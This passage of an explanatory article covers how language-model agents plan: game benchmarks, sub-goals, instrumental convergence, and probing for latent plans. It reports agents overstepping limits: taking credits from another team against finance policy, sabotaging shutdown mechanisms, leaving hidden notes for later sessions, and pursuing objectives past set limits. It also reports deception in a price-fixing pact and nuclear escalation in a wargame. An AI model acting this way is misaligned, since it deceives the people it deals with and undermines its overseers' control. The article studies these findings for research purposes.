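All six of GPT-5.2's wins came in the eight games with deadlines. If deadlines had made no difference, the chance of this would have been about 3%. However, Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios might explain the reversal.

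In one game with a 12-turn limit, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had not followed through on a nuclear threat, and Claude thought its opponent might be losing its resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won outright. In another game, GPT-5.2 generally showed restraint for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear campaign on the last turn. Gemini had forecast a conventional attack. A random accident built into the simulation turned the campaign into all-out war.

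Payne describes GPT-5.2 as exploiting the reputation it had built up. A simpler explanation is that it was cautious by default and stopped being cautious when defeat was imminent. It was just as cautious in the games without a deadline, and lost all of them. In the reasoning Payne quotes from the last turn, GPT-5.2 justifies the attack by the need to stop the enemy in time and does not mention Gemini's false expectations.

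The forecasts failed for much the same reason in both games. Claude and Gemini relied on GPT-5.2's past behaviour, but the deadline had changed GPT-5.2's incentives. An opponent who is about to lose, and who faces no retaliation on a later turn, has little reason to stay cautious. Without deadlines, past behaviour predicted later behaviour well, and Claude's forecasts missed by an average of only 85 points on a 1,000-point escalation scale.

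The models also never chose any of the eight available concessions in about 650 decisions, even when they were losing. But every game ended with a winner, so conceding may have had little benefit. The models played only one another, so the results don't show how well they would do against experienced people.

### Bargaining with suppliers and rivals

The goal in Vending-Bench 2, a test created by the AI testing company Andon Labs, is closer to ordinary work. An agent has to run a simulated vending machine business profitably for a year. Epoch AI reports each model's score as an average over five runs. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a third-party summary, the agent starts with $500 and handles 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or switch the goods, and others go out of business. Andon Labs calculated that a good strategy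 could make about $63,000 in the year, far more than models earned when the test came out.

A competitive version of the simulation adds rivals that can also plan. In Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines on a busy San Francisco street and could email one another under pseudonyms. They soon began coordinating prices. Sol proposed a minimum price, then sold below it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. This figure is not comparable with the $63,000 because the machines competed for customers.

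An agreement on a minimum price is a kind of prisoner's dilemma, since all the sellers profit if everyone keeps to it but each is tempted to undercut the rest. Sol may have planned from the start to break the agreement, which would be a strategy, though a dishonest one. Or it may have proposed the agreement sincerely and then given in to the prospect of the next sale, which would be greedy in the sense that Wang and colleagues describe. The final balances don't show which happened, though Sol evidently did not gain enough to overtake Opus 5.

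### Learning a game by playing it

Training data can include a great deal about Civilization and the prisoner's dilemma. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* uses a more obscure board game, in which one player explores a wilderness full of hostile creatures and other obstacles. The agent has to discover and achieve up to 21 objectives. It plays the opening part of the game ten times, taking notes as it goes. It can use the first eight attempts to experiment, because its score is the better of the last two. An experienced person needs two to four hours for each attempt.

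The first results were poor. As Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported in July, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve even over 30 attempts. Much of the difficulty lay in what the game calls fatigue. The player's deck of 24 cards serves as both health and time. Fatigue removes cards from it, and the day ends when the deck is empty. Epoch AI's figures fit a simple formula in which the deck loses one card per round plus *f* cards to fatigue, so that a day lasts

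24 / (1 + *f*) rounds

An expert keeps *f* to about 0.6 and gets 15 rounds, while random play has an *f* of 3.5 and gets 5.3 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both averaged an *f* of 2.1, which gave them 7.7 rounds. They often pursued an objective before dealing with whatever was wearing them down.

The agents also experimented too little. There are 32 broad types of deck, and the choice of deck may double the best achievable score. Yet in the attempts set aside for learning, every model used its most frequent type at least half the time, and some never tried another.

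These findings were out of date by late September. Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card. Epoch AI banned the card, which the best human player had also used, because it let players bypass much of the game's strategy. Even so, Epoch AI now says that frontier models outperform the median person on average and occasionally match the best. The comparison group was 13 people with varying experience, who played under conditions as close to the agents' as possible. The best of them achieved all 21 objectives.

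Models have also begun to learn from their attempts. Epoch AI measures this by comparing a model's score after ten attempts with its score when it has only two. In the July tests, the difference was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from the extra practice under one set of conditions, and other leading models had gained two or three. Recall of training text does not easily explain these gains, since the models improved by using notes on their own earlier attempts. Models have improved similarly fast at Slay the Spire, a single-player card game. Months before October, leading models could barely win, but they now win more than 90% of games on the easiest setting and up to 20% on the hardest.

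### When the agent must discover the goal

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the nonprofit ARC Prize, consists of small, abstract games without instructions or a stated goal. The agent has to find out what its actions do, work out what counts as winning, and then win. People can solve all of the games, but leading models scored under 1% when ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a very different result. On 96% of levels, Astra used fewer actions than the median person who completed them. It wrote notes in a compact notation of its own, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves should follow. But its score depended heavily on the scaffold. ARC Prize's standard scaffold lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. A second scaffold, adapted to OpenAI's models, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning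 from one request to the next and compresses long records so the model can keep using them.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The gap between the two setups supports the system view's prediction that changing the software around a model can greatly change how well it plans. Astra's score generally rose with reasoning effort in the standard setup, but effort hardly mattered in the adapted one. Presumably, an agent that loses its earlier reasoning has to work out the game again from its notes, and more effort helps it do this.

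But the adapted setup only preserves work the model has already done. It contains no information about the games and does no planning. A dispatcher who forgot every morning why the trucks were where they were would also plan badly, and a memory aid would help greatly without doing the planning. The people who tried ARC-AGI-3 kept their memories between moves, so the adapted setup is arguably the fairer comparison with them. And since Astra scored 62.7% even without it, better models must account for much of the rise from under 1% in March.

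The system view better fits a third setup, in which Astra could also write and run programs. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat, predict the patrols, and check its predictions against what happened. Some of the planning took place in software outside the model, although the model had written that software.

A scaffold that suits one model may not suit another. In the Earthborne Rangers test, Epoch AI varied how much text could accumulate before the software summarized it. With earlier summarization, at 250,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points better, but Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points worse. A ranking of models under one setting may therefore partly reflect which models that setting suits.

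ARC-AGI-3 has fixed rules and no opponent that adapts to the agent, so near-perfect scores on it don't show that better memory would be enough in a contest. Civilization would be a good test of this. Andrews and colleagues suggest software that checks on rivals at regular intervals and tracks an agent's unfinished commitments. If the same models won many more games with this software, poor monitoring and follow-through would explain many of their earlier defeats. If they saw every threat in time and still lost, the weakness would be in how they respond.

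## How intermediate sub-goals arise

The agents that played Civilization were assigned one goal, to win, but wrote themselves many smaller commitments along the way. Any long plan depends on sub-goals like these. A model can arrive at them by reasoning back from the goal, by dividing the task up as it writes, or by repeating the stages that people usually list for such work. Some sub-goals, such as getting money, help with so many goals that one might expect almost any planner to adopt them.

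### Working backward to what is missing

*Backward chaining* starts from the goal and looks for an action that would achieve it. If one of that action's preconditions doesn't hold, it becomes a sub-goal, and the planner looks for an action that would achieve that in turn. With the truck in Leeds and the parcel in York, the chain is short:

| Fact needed | Action that would achieve it | Preconditions that already hold | Precondition still missing |
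|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel in Leeds | Unload in Leeds | Truck in Leeds | Parcel in truck |
| Parcel in truck | Load in York | Parcel in York | Truck in York |
| Truck in York | Drive to York | All | None |

Read from the bottom up, the actions are to drive to York, load and unload, which leaves the parcel in York. The truck started in Leeds, so "truck in Leeds" never became a sub-goal, but the drive to York made it false. The planner has to notice this conflict and add a drive back before the unloading. Backward chaining adds sub-goals for unmet conditions but does not check that conditions already met stay true, so a planner also needs to run the plan forward, state by state, as a validator does.

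The great advantage of working backward from the goal is that the planner can ignore irrelevant actions. If the truck could drive to any of 50 cities, a planner working forward would have 49 possible first journeys to consider. Working backward, it would consider only the journey to York, where the parcel is. The idea is nearly as old as artificial intelligence. In 1957 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon devised means–ends analysis, in which a program picks an action that would reduce the difference between the present state and the goal, then tries to make that action possible.

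### Facts that no plan can avoid

Some sub-goals are optional and others are not. Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia (2011), in *Ordered Landmarks in Planning*, define a *landmark* as a fact that must be true at some point in every valid plan. If *s*₀ is the starting state and *s*ᵢ is the state after *i* actions, then *L* is a landmark when every plan of any length *n* that reaches the goal satisfies

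*L* ∈ *s*ᵢ for some *i* from 0 to *n*

"Truck in York" and "parcel in truck" are both landmarks. One way to check whether a fact is a landmark is to forbid it and see whether the problem still has a solution. If the truck can't enter York, nothing can fetch the parcel. If a second truck were already in York, the first truck's visit would no longer be a landmark, because the second truck could make the delivery. The visit might still be a sensible sub-goal if the second truck were expensive to run.

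Hoffmann and colleagues prove that deciding whether a fact is a landmark is, in the worst case, as hard as deciding whether a planning problem has any solution. A landmark is a fact that every successful plan must make true, so the planner has to rule out every plan that avoids it. Choosing a sub-goal is easier, because one workable plan is enough to justify it. The earlier finding that longer written reasoning barely improved models' judgements about landmarks is therefore less damning. A model can judge landmarks poorly and still have a good reason to send the truck to York.

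Landmarks also have an order. The truck must be in York just before the parcel is in the truck for the first time, though someone could load the parcel again later in Leeds. Other orders merely save effort. To build a tower with block A on B and B on C, a planner should put B on C first. If it starts by putting A on B, it will have to lift A off again before it can move B. Hoffmann and colleagues call this a *reasonable* order. A model that pursued sub-goals in the order the prompt listed them would often get this order wrong.

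Good sub-goals make the search much smaller. If they divide a twenty-step delivery plan into five stretches of four steps, the planner has at most 5 × 256 = 1,280 sequences to consider, instead of more than a trillion. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this approach in eight domains by first estimating the landmarks and then giving them to existing planning programs as a series of small tasks. A program called FF became consistently faster, sometimes dramatically, and another called LPG became faster in about half the domains. The plans were usually slightly longer, presumably because the best way to reach one landmark can leave the planner badly placed for the next.

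### Splitting a task in written reasoning

A language model has no built-in procedure for backward chaining, but it can do something similar in writing, whether or not the prompt asks for it. Researchers usually measure this by having another model label each step of the written reasoning. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) counts a step as sub-goal setting if it explicitly proposes an intermediate target before work on that target begins, and as backward chaining if it reasons from the desired outcome towards the inputs. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) instead defines backward chaining as splitting a goal into prerequisites, so rates from different studies may not be comparable.

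*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) studies both habits in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines a few numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. In one example the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4, and the target is 32. Because 32 is 8 × 4, a player can set the 4 aside and try to make 8 from the other three, which gives (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. This sub-goal reduces the number of possible expressions from 7,680 with four numbers to 192 with three, if each number must appear once and every order and bracketing is counted.

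Researchers trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with identical reinforcement learning on the arithmetic game Countdown. Both started with low scores, but Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%. Before this training, Qwen already set sub-goals, worked backward, checked its results and abandoned failing approaches more often than Llama did. Size did not explain this difference, because Qwen also did these things more often than a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

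To test whether these habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues first trained Llama on a small set of worked solutions that showed all four. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama did about as well as Qwen. It did equally well when every worked solution reached a wrong answer. Solutions padded to the same length with meaningless filler did not help. The improvement evidently came from examples of how to approach the problem, and correct answers added little.

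But in the Llama model that had learned all four habits, reinforcement learning made checking results and abandoning failed approaches more common, and sub-goal setting and backward chaining rarer. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that the habits training strengthens depend on the task. In Countdown, a small puzzle, a guess takes one line of text and a moment to check, so trying many combinations works well. Thinking about prerequisites should be more useful when each attempt takes a lot of time or effort, as when a truck has to drive to York.

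A habit can also be labelled less often without becoming less common. Late in its training, Qwen stopped writing sentences such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and went through candidate answers until it reached the right one, still checking them but without saying so. A model could likewise keep working towards sub-goals after it stopped announcing them, and a study that labels only the written text would miss this. Sub-goal setting and backward chaining did each survive training when Gandhi and colleagues taught them alongside only the habit of abandoning failed approaches. The decline therefore seems to depend on what other methods a model has available.

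### Stages copied from text

A model planning an office move can list a survey, a floor plan, a removal firm and a weekend for the move without reasoning backward from the goal, because many people have published such lists. Copied stages are often good because the people who wrote them had usually discovered which preconditions cause trouble. The lists become unreliable when a case is unusual, for instance if the new office has no lift and the company owns a two-tonne printing press.

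Researchers can test whether a model is copying or reasoning by changing a task so that a familiar step becomes pointless. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model received a small maze as a grid of characters and moved one square at a time towards a goal. In one version, a locked door blocked the way, and the model had to fetch a key. It did so in all 100 runs, and 98.7% of its moves were the best available. Another version had a key but no door. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wasted moves took it towards the key.

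The drop from 100% to 17% shows that the agent mostly fetched the key because it needed it. The remaining 17% seem to reflect an association, since stories and games are full of keys that turn out to matter, and a person might also pick one up just in case. Some of the 17% may have been accidents, because the agent collected the key automatically when it entered the key's square. But in a third maze with two equally short routes, it collected a useless key on one of them in 67% of runs, while an indifferent agent would have done so at most about half the time. The same agent can therefore have both sub-goals it copied and sub-goals it worked out, and the two can't be told apart in a task where the usual step is necessary.

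Models can learn from training text to look for sub-goals, as well as learning the sub-goals themselves. Gandhi and colleagues searched 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web text and found that checking and backtracking were rare even there. They then selected documents that displayed four habits, including checking, backtracking and sub-goal setting. They had a model rewrite these documents as questions, thoughts and answers, and trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of the result. After reinforcement learning, this Llama matched Qwen. A control model, trained on the same amount of mathematical text with few signs of the habits, improved little. Because the enriched text contained all four habits, the experiment cannot separate the effect of sub-goal setting from that of the others.

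Developers have noticed the value of such text. *DESIGNER* (2025), which describes a method for producing training data, includes instructions for scoring web pages out of five, with one point for explicit sub-goal setting and another for backward chaining. A model trained on pages that scored well would have learned to split tasks partly because someone chose text that would teach it to. Outsiders who cannot inspect a model's training data have little chance of telling whether its developers intended it to learn this or whether it emerged without their planning it.

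### Sub-goals that help with almost any goal

Money, information and time help with nearly every project. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that advanced AI systems would tend to seek such things whatever their designers had asked for. The transcript of the accompanying talk, Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), uses the example of a chess-playing robot. A sufficiently capable one would try to stay on, because it can't play chess when switched off. It would try to get more computing power to improve its play. It would also resist any change to its goal, because a robot with a different goal would play less chess. Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) reduces each of these drives to a conditional. For example, if the goal is to play good chess and more resources would help, then the system should try to get more resources.

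*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) credits a leading statement of the general thesis to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Roughly, some things raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, and so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The thesis is useful because it allows predictions about an agent whose goal is unknown. Its weak point is the step from "would help" to "will pursue". An agent that weighs costs and benefits should adopt a sub-goal only when

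*V* × [P(success with the sub-goal) − P(success without it)] > cost

where *V* is how much the agent values success. Suppose that delivering the parcel is worth 100 and that filling the tank raises the chance of delivery from 90% to 99%. The gain is nine, so a fuel stop that costs two is worthwhile. Hiring a spare truck might then raise the chance from 99% to 99.5%. That is worth half a point, and no sensible firm would pay 20 for it. The spare truck would help with almost any delivery and still not be worth having.

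Much of the argument about instrumental sub-goals concerns the right-hand side of this inequality. Omohundro assumes that an agent has no particular reason to care whom it hurts while getting resources, which leaves out a large part of the cost. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* objects that agents have several goals and are not always willing to pursue one at the expense of the rest. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a similar point about language models, whose training text expresses many different human aims and values. This is a fair objection to the picture of a machine that single-mindedly pursues one goal. It is less reassuring about a model working on a particular task, because training on text that expresses many values doesn't guarantee that the model will give them weight while it is trying to finish.

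In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the thesis that power is useful for many different final goals. He doubts that it predicts much unless one knows the agent's final goals, because options often can't be ranked by power alone. For example, a second truck and a warehouse both extend what a haulage firm can do, but which extends it more depends on the firm's aims. Tarsney considers the thesis more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and an agent booking a delivery is far from that position. Different goals can also call for opposite sub-goals, as when one customer needs a truck sent to York and another needs it kept in Leeds.

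*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) disputes only the drive to preserve one's own goals. It argues that an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, and so is not failing to take the necessary means to any goal it has. Defenders can reply that the agent would take precautions earlier, while it still has the goal and can foresee losing it. Either way, the objection does not apply to sub-goals such as getting fuel or money.

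Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) dismissed the idea that AI systems would develop drives such as self-preservation. The worry looks fanciful for an ordinary chess program, which cannot represent its own power supply or protect it, but an agent with a command line can read about its budget, deadline and scheduled shutdown, and it has tools that affect all three.

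### Tests with goals but no assigned shortcut

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) introduced InstrumentalEval, the first benchmark devoted to these sub-goals in language models. The paper examined whether models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. The benchmark has 76 written scenarios in six categories, including evading shutdown, self-replication and hiding unwanted behaviour. The model responds to each scenario, and a second model judges whether the response shows the behaviour in question.

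Some of the scenarios nearly assign the sub-goal. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) reproduces one in which the model manages a project that has fallen behind. The prompt says that the boss may replace the model and cares only about results, then asks for a progress report. Another prompt asks for any steps that people "may not immediately notice". A model that responds with a concealed manoeuvre may simply be giving the kind of answer the prompt invites.

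Alparslan and colleagues ran the benchmark on versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think released from successive points in its training. The share of responses judged instrumental was 25% after training on examples and 38% after training on preferences. It peaked at 46% early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 12% by the end. Compared with the example-trained version, the final model gained the behaviour on three tasks and lost it on 13. In a larger model from the same family, the share started at 36% and ended at 22%.

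The peak is doubtful, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of responses at that point. Agreement was 88% for the final model, so the low final rate is more reliable. The researchers' 1,024-token limit on responses may also be a problem. If later versions wrote more reasoning before they answered, as models often do after reinforcement learning, the judge would have seen fewer of their finished answers. The fall is still evidence against any simple rule that more reinforcement learning produces more of these sub-goals. Alparslan and colleagues point out that a reward for correct mathematics or code gives a model little direct reason to seek resources or avoid shutdown.

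*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) provides stronger evidence because its agents could act. The study gave ten models seven office-style jobs on a simulated computer, such as submitting a training job before a deadline or keeping a cloud service within its budget. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut that was not in the instructions. In the budget job, the agent could cut back services and ask for an extension, or it could take credits from another team without the approval required by the finance policy. Other shortcuts involved interfering with a scheduled shutdown or leaving hidden notes for later sessions.

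Agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues varied one feature of the jobs at a time, and the differences they report correspond to these counts:

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| The same, with critical stakes | 4 |
| The same, with critical stakes and existential wording | 3 |
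| Vague policy on the shortcut | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 accounted for none. The job mattered almost as much as the model. Three of the seven jobs produced 73 of the cases.

### Strategy, obedience or habit

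The counts give some evidence that the shortcuts were strategic, in the modest sense that the agents took them because they helped. Agents used a permitted shortcut 17 times when it was useful and once when it was not. Blocking the official route, which made the shortcut necessary, raised the count from four to 37. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the records and confirmed 83 of the 86 cases as shortcuts aimed at the task. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the official route first.

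Backward chaining would produce that pattern. In one run of the budget job, GLM-5.1 cut back services and was still 500 credits short. The missing credits were an unmet precondition, so the agent transferred credits from another team, noting that the finance department would reconcile the accounts later. This plan had one or two steps and served the assigned task. It does not suggest that GLM-5.1 had a general drive to acquire credits, like the drives Omohundro described, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no coherent planning against the users' interests. GPT-5.5 met the same obstacle, reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. It presumably could have found the transfer too, so the two models probably differed in how much weight they gave to the policy.

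Higher stakes made no difference, but this is only weak evidence against strategy. An agent that weighs benefits against drawbacks should accept greater drawbacks when success is worth more, provided the shortcut makes success more likely. The researchers raised the stakes only in versions where the official route was open, and with that route open agents completed 99% of the jobs, so the shortcut could hardly improve their chances. Multiplying a near-zero gain in probability by a larger *V* still gives almost nothing. A test that raised the stakes while the official route was blocked would be much more informative.

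Over-literal obedience also explains part of the behaviour. The user asks the agent to keep the service running, a policy file forbids one way to do that, and the agent gives the user's request priority. Vague policies led to more shortcuts. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models on the three most affected jobs, agents facing a blocked route took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder of the policy cut this to four, and so did an approved way to report that the route was blocked. An agent determined to succeed regardless of the rules would have ignored both. But ignorance of the rules cannot be the main explanation, because in 69 of the 83 confirmed cases the agent had, before acting, opened the policy or another document stating the limit.

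Earlier work shows that a model's instructions can strongly affect whether it resists shutdown. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish reported in 2025 that models solving simple mathematics problems often sabotaged a shutdown mechanism. According to Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, Rajamanoharan and Nanda then found that ambiguous instructions could explain much of this. A model told to finish the problems, but not clearly told that shutdown takes priority, may disable the mechanism even if it places no value on staying switched on.

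The third possibility is that training rewarded a habit of persisting. If a model is rewarded only for finishing a task, looking for a workaround will earn reward more often than stopping to report a problem, whether or not the model calculates anything at the time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that a long-running model had kept pursuing an assigned objective past limits at which earlier models had stopped. The large differences between developers' models in *Instrumental Choices* also suggest that training matters more than any general logic linking goals to sub-goals. All ten models faced the same incentives, but the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 17% of runs and the other eight in 2.2%.

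It is hard to tell from an agent's behavior whether it takes a useful shortcut out of habit or as part of a strategy, because training would reward a habit of taking shortcuts where they are useful. The best available check is the test in which the shortcut was permitted but useless. Agents took it in only one case in 210, fewer than a crude habit of trying every tool would have produced, so any habit involved must depend on whether the shortcut helps. In the maze, however, the smaller GPT-OSS-20B collected a useless key in 17% of runs. Keys may have stronger associations than budget transfers do, or the models may differ. Running both tests on the same models would help decide between these explanations.

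## Do models form plans before they write them?

A model could settle on a sub-goal, or a whole plan, without writing any of it down, so its written reasoning may not show all of its planning. Researchers call this unwritten planning *latent planning*.

A model could store such a plan in its *activity*, the long list of numbers that each of its layers produces for each token. When the model writes a token, it can draw on its activity at all the earlier ones, so anything it works out at the end of a user's request could affect a word it writes 50 tokens later.

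### Predictable without a plan

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, looked for plans with *probes*, small networks that learn to predict a property of a model's answer from the model's internal activity. The researchers recorded this activity at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. From it, the probes predicted how long the answer would be, which option the model would choose after explaining its choice, and which animal would appear in a story. The probes beat chance on all six properties tested, in models with seven or eight billion parameters, and worked better on the larger models within each family. When the researchers asked the models how long their answers would be, the models' predictions were much less accurate than the probes'. Dong and colleagues concluded that models plan their responses in advance.

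Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, object that being able to predict what a model will write doesn't show that the model planned it. For example, if a model is writing 0, 2, 4 and so on, a probe could probably detect the number 20 in the model's activity long before the model writes it, even though the model only adds two at each step.

The objection applies to more than counting. Dong and colleagues had their models always choose the likeliest next token, so each prompt led to exactly one answer. If *x* is the prompt, *F* is the process of running the model to the end, and *g* picks out the property of interest, the probe is trying to predict

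*g*(*F*(*x*))

This depends on the prompt alone, so a probe powerful enough to imitate the model could predict the property perfectly from any activity that recorded the prompt, even if the model had planned nothing. The actual probes were far too small to do that, which is a fair defence of the study. But small probes can still use simple cues in the prompt. For example, a request for an essay gets a longer answer than a request for a date, and a story that opens on a farm is more likely to include a cow than a shark.

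Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment with an added test. Each model read the opening sentence of a children's story and wrote a second sentence that introduced a new animal. On Llama-3-8B, which Dong and colleagues had also used, the probes worked about as well as before. The researchers then replaced each model's activity at the last token of a prompt, in every layer, with activity from a prompt that had produced a different animal. If that activity contained the plan, the other animal should have appeared. It did in fewer than 10% of cases for every model, and the original animal usually still appeared.

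The sentences also showed little preparation for a particular animal. In one, a "small, curious fox" ran into a garage, and those adjectives would suit almost any animal. The experiment doesn't prove that the models had no plan, because a plan stored at earlier tokens could have survived the replacement. But it suggests that the choice of animal mostly didn't depend on the information the probes used. Dong and colleagues had left open whether the activity they read influences the answer.

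### Two causal conditions

Hanna and Ameisen therefore define latent planning by its effects. A model that has read *n* tokens is planning if something in its internal activity does both of the following:

1. It causes the model to produce a particular word or concept at position *n* + *k*, where *k* is greater than 1.
2. It causes the model to produce earlier words that make the later one fit.

They call the first forward planning and the second backward planning. They illustrate the difference with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". When a model reads "Texas", it may already have activity that represents "Austin", and removing that activity may stop it from writing "Austin" later. That would be forward planning but not backward planning, because the model did not choose "is" to prepare for "Austin" and would have written it whatever the capital was called.

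In the parcel example, a dispatcher who knows that the parcel will end up in Leeds has only a forecast. The forecast becomes a plan when the truck goes to York because the parcel needs to get to Leeds. The second condition is a small-scale version of backward chaining.

The test can miss some plans because the best first step towards a goal is often the obvious one, which a model would take with or without a plan. Good experiments therefore need cases where the later word requires an earlier word that the model would not otherwise have chosen.

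### A rhyme chosen at the line break

Planning would help in writing rhyming verse, because a line has to lead sensibly to a word with the right sound. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes couplets. They trained a second network to describe much of the model's activity in terms of 30 million *features*. A feature is a pattern that is usually inactive and often corresponds to something recognisable, such as rabbits or a particular rhyming sound. Researchers can strengthen or suppress a feature while the model runs and see what changes.

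Given a first line about someone who sees a carrot and has "to grab it", Claude completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude wrote the first word of the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise and find a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it. The "rabbit" features had also helped produce the word "like", since a comparison is an easy way to get a rabbit into a line about hunger.

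The researchers could also steer Claude toward a word of their choice by strengthening the feature for that word. In a poem about moonlight, strengthening "green" changed a line about the "peaceful night" to "Upon the meadow's verdant green". They tried "green" and "rabbit" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and Claude ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. In the carrot poem, making the change at any token other than the line break had no effect.

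The 70% figure measures forward planning better than backward planning. For example, the researchers list "who tried to be helpful and green", from a poem about a chatbot, as a success. The line ends on the chosen word, "green", but nothing earlier in the line leads up to it.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed the features in the others, or Claude may sometimes improvise, so it is also hard to tell how often Claude plans its lines. They say their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the paper presents cases where it worked. Still, the experiments show that the model can plan a line of verse, so a system trained to predict the next word can sometimes prepare for a later one.

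### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen studied how this ability develops as models grow, using Alibaba's open Qwen-3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They began with a task that requires a much shorter plan, in which a model continues the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant". Because the article comes first, the model has a good reason to write "an" only if it has already chosen a word that begins with a vowel sound.

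The test had 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 353 called for "a" and 105 for "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time without planning, so the informative score is the share of "an" cases a model gets right. The two smallest models always wrote "a". The score rose smoothly across the mid-sized models and passed 80% at 14 billion parameters.

The smaller models could fail even when they were able to work out the later word. In a second task, some animals leave a group and the model completes a sentence beginning "Now there". If one dog remains, the verb should be "is". When the researchers supplied the correct verb, the small models got the number right every time, but when they chose the verb themselves, they could produce phrases such as "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction but didn't use the result in time to choose the verb.

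In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for accountants were active at the word "is", before the article. These activated other features involved in choosing between "a" and "an", which in turn made "an" more likely. Hanna and Ameisen tested this explanation by changing the features for the planned word:

| Change to the planned word's features | Cases used | Effect when "an" was correct | Effect when "a" was correct |
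|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | Those the model had got right | "An" became less likely | Almost none |
| Multiplied by five | Those the model had got wrong | "An" became much more likely | Almost none |

The model presumably writes "a" by default, unless the planned word overrides it. Strengthening the same number of randomly chosen features did not improve the models' performance, so the effect did not come from just any disturbance to them.

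Hanna and Ameisen tested whether "accountant" makes "an" more likely simply because the two words often occur together. When they changed the features for the planned word but held all the others fixed, the effects were much weaker, so most of the influence must pass through the intermediate features that choose the article. The model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, in which case it isn't looking ahead at all. That is harder to believe of "is 1 dog left", where the researchers found a similar mechanism.

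This planning ability is patchy. When choosing between "el" and "la" before a Spanish noun, even the largest model got at most 60% of the "la" cases right, and the researchers found few features for planned words. They suggest that models learn to plan separately for each kind of sentence, starting with those that matter most for predicting text. The ability emerges gradually as models get larger. The smallest models lack it, and the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models have a partial version. When these mid-sized models failed on "an", far fewer features for the planned word were active than when they succeeded.

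### Couplets that reach the rhyme unprepared

The article task requires a model to anticipate only the word after the next one. To test for longer plans, Hanna and Ameisen returned to couplets, using 985 opening lines on subjects from war to food. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of the couplets with a full rhyme, or about 80% when matching vowels also counted as a rhyme.

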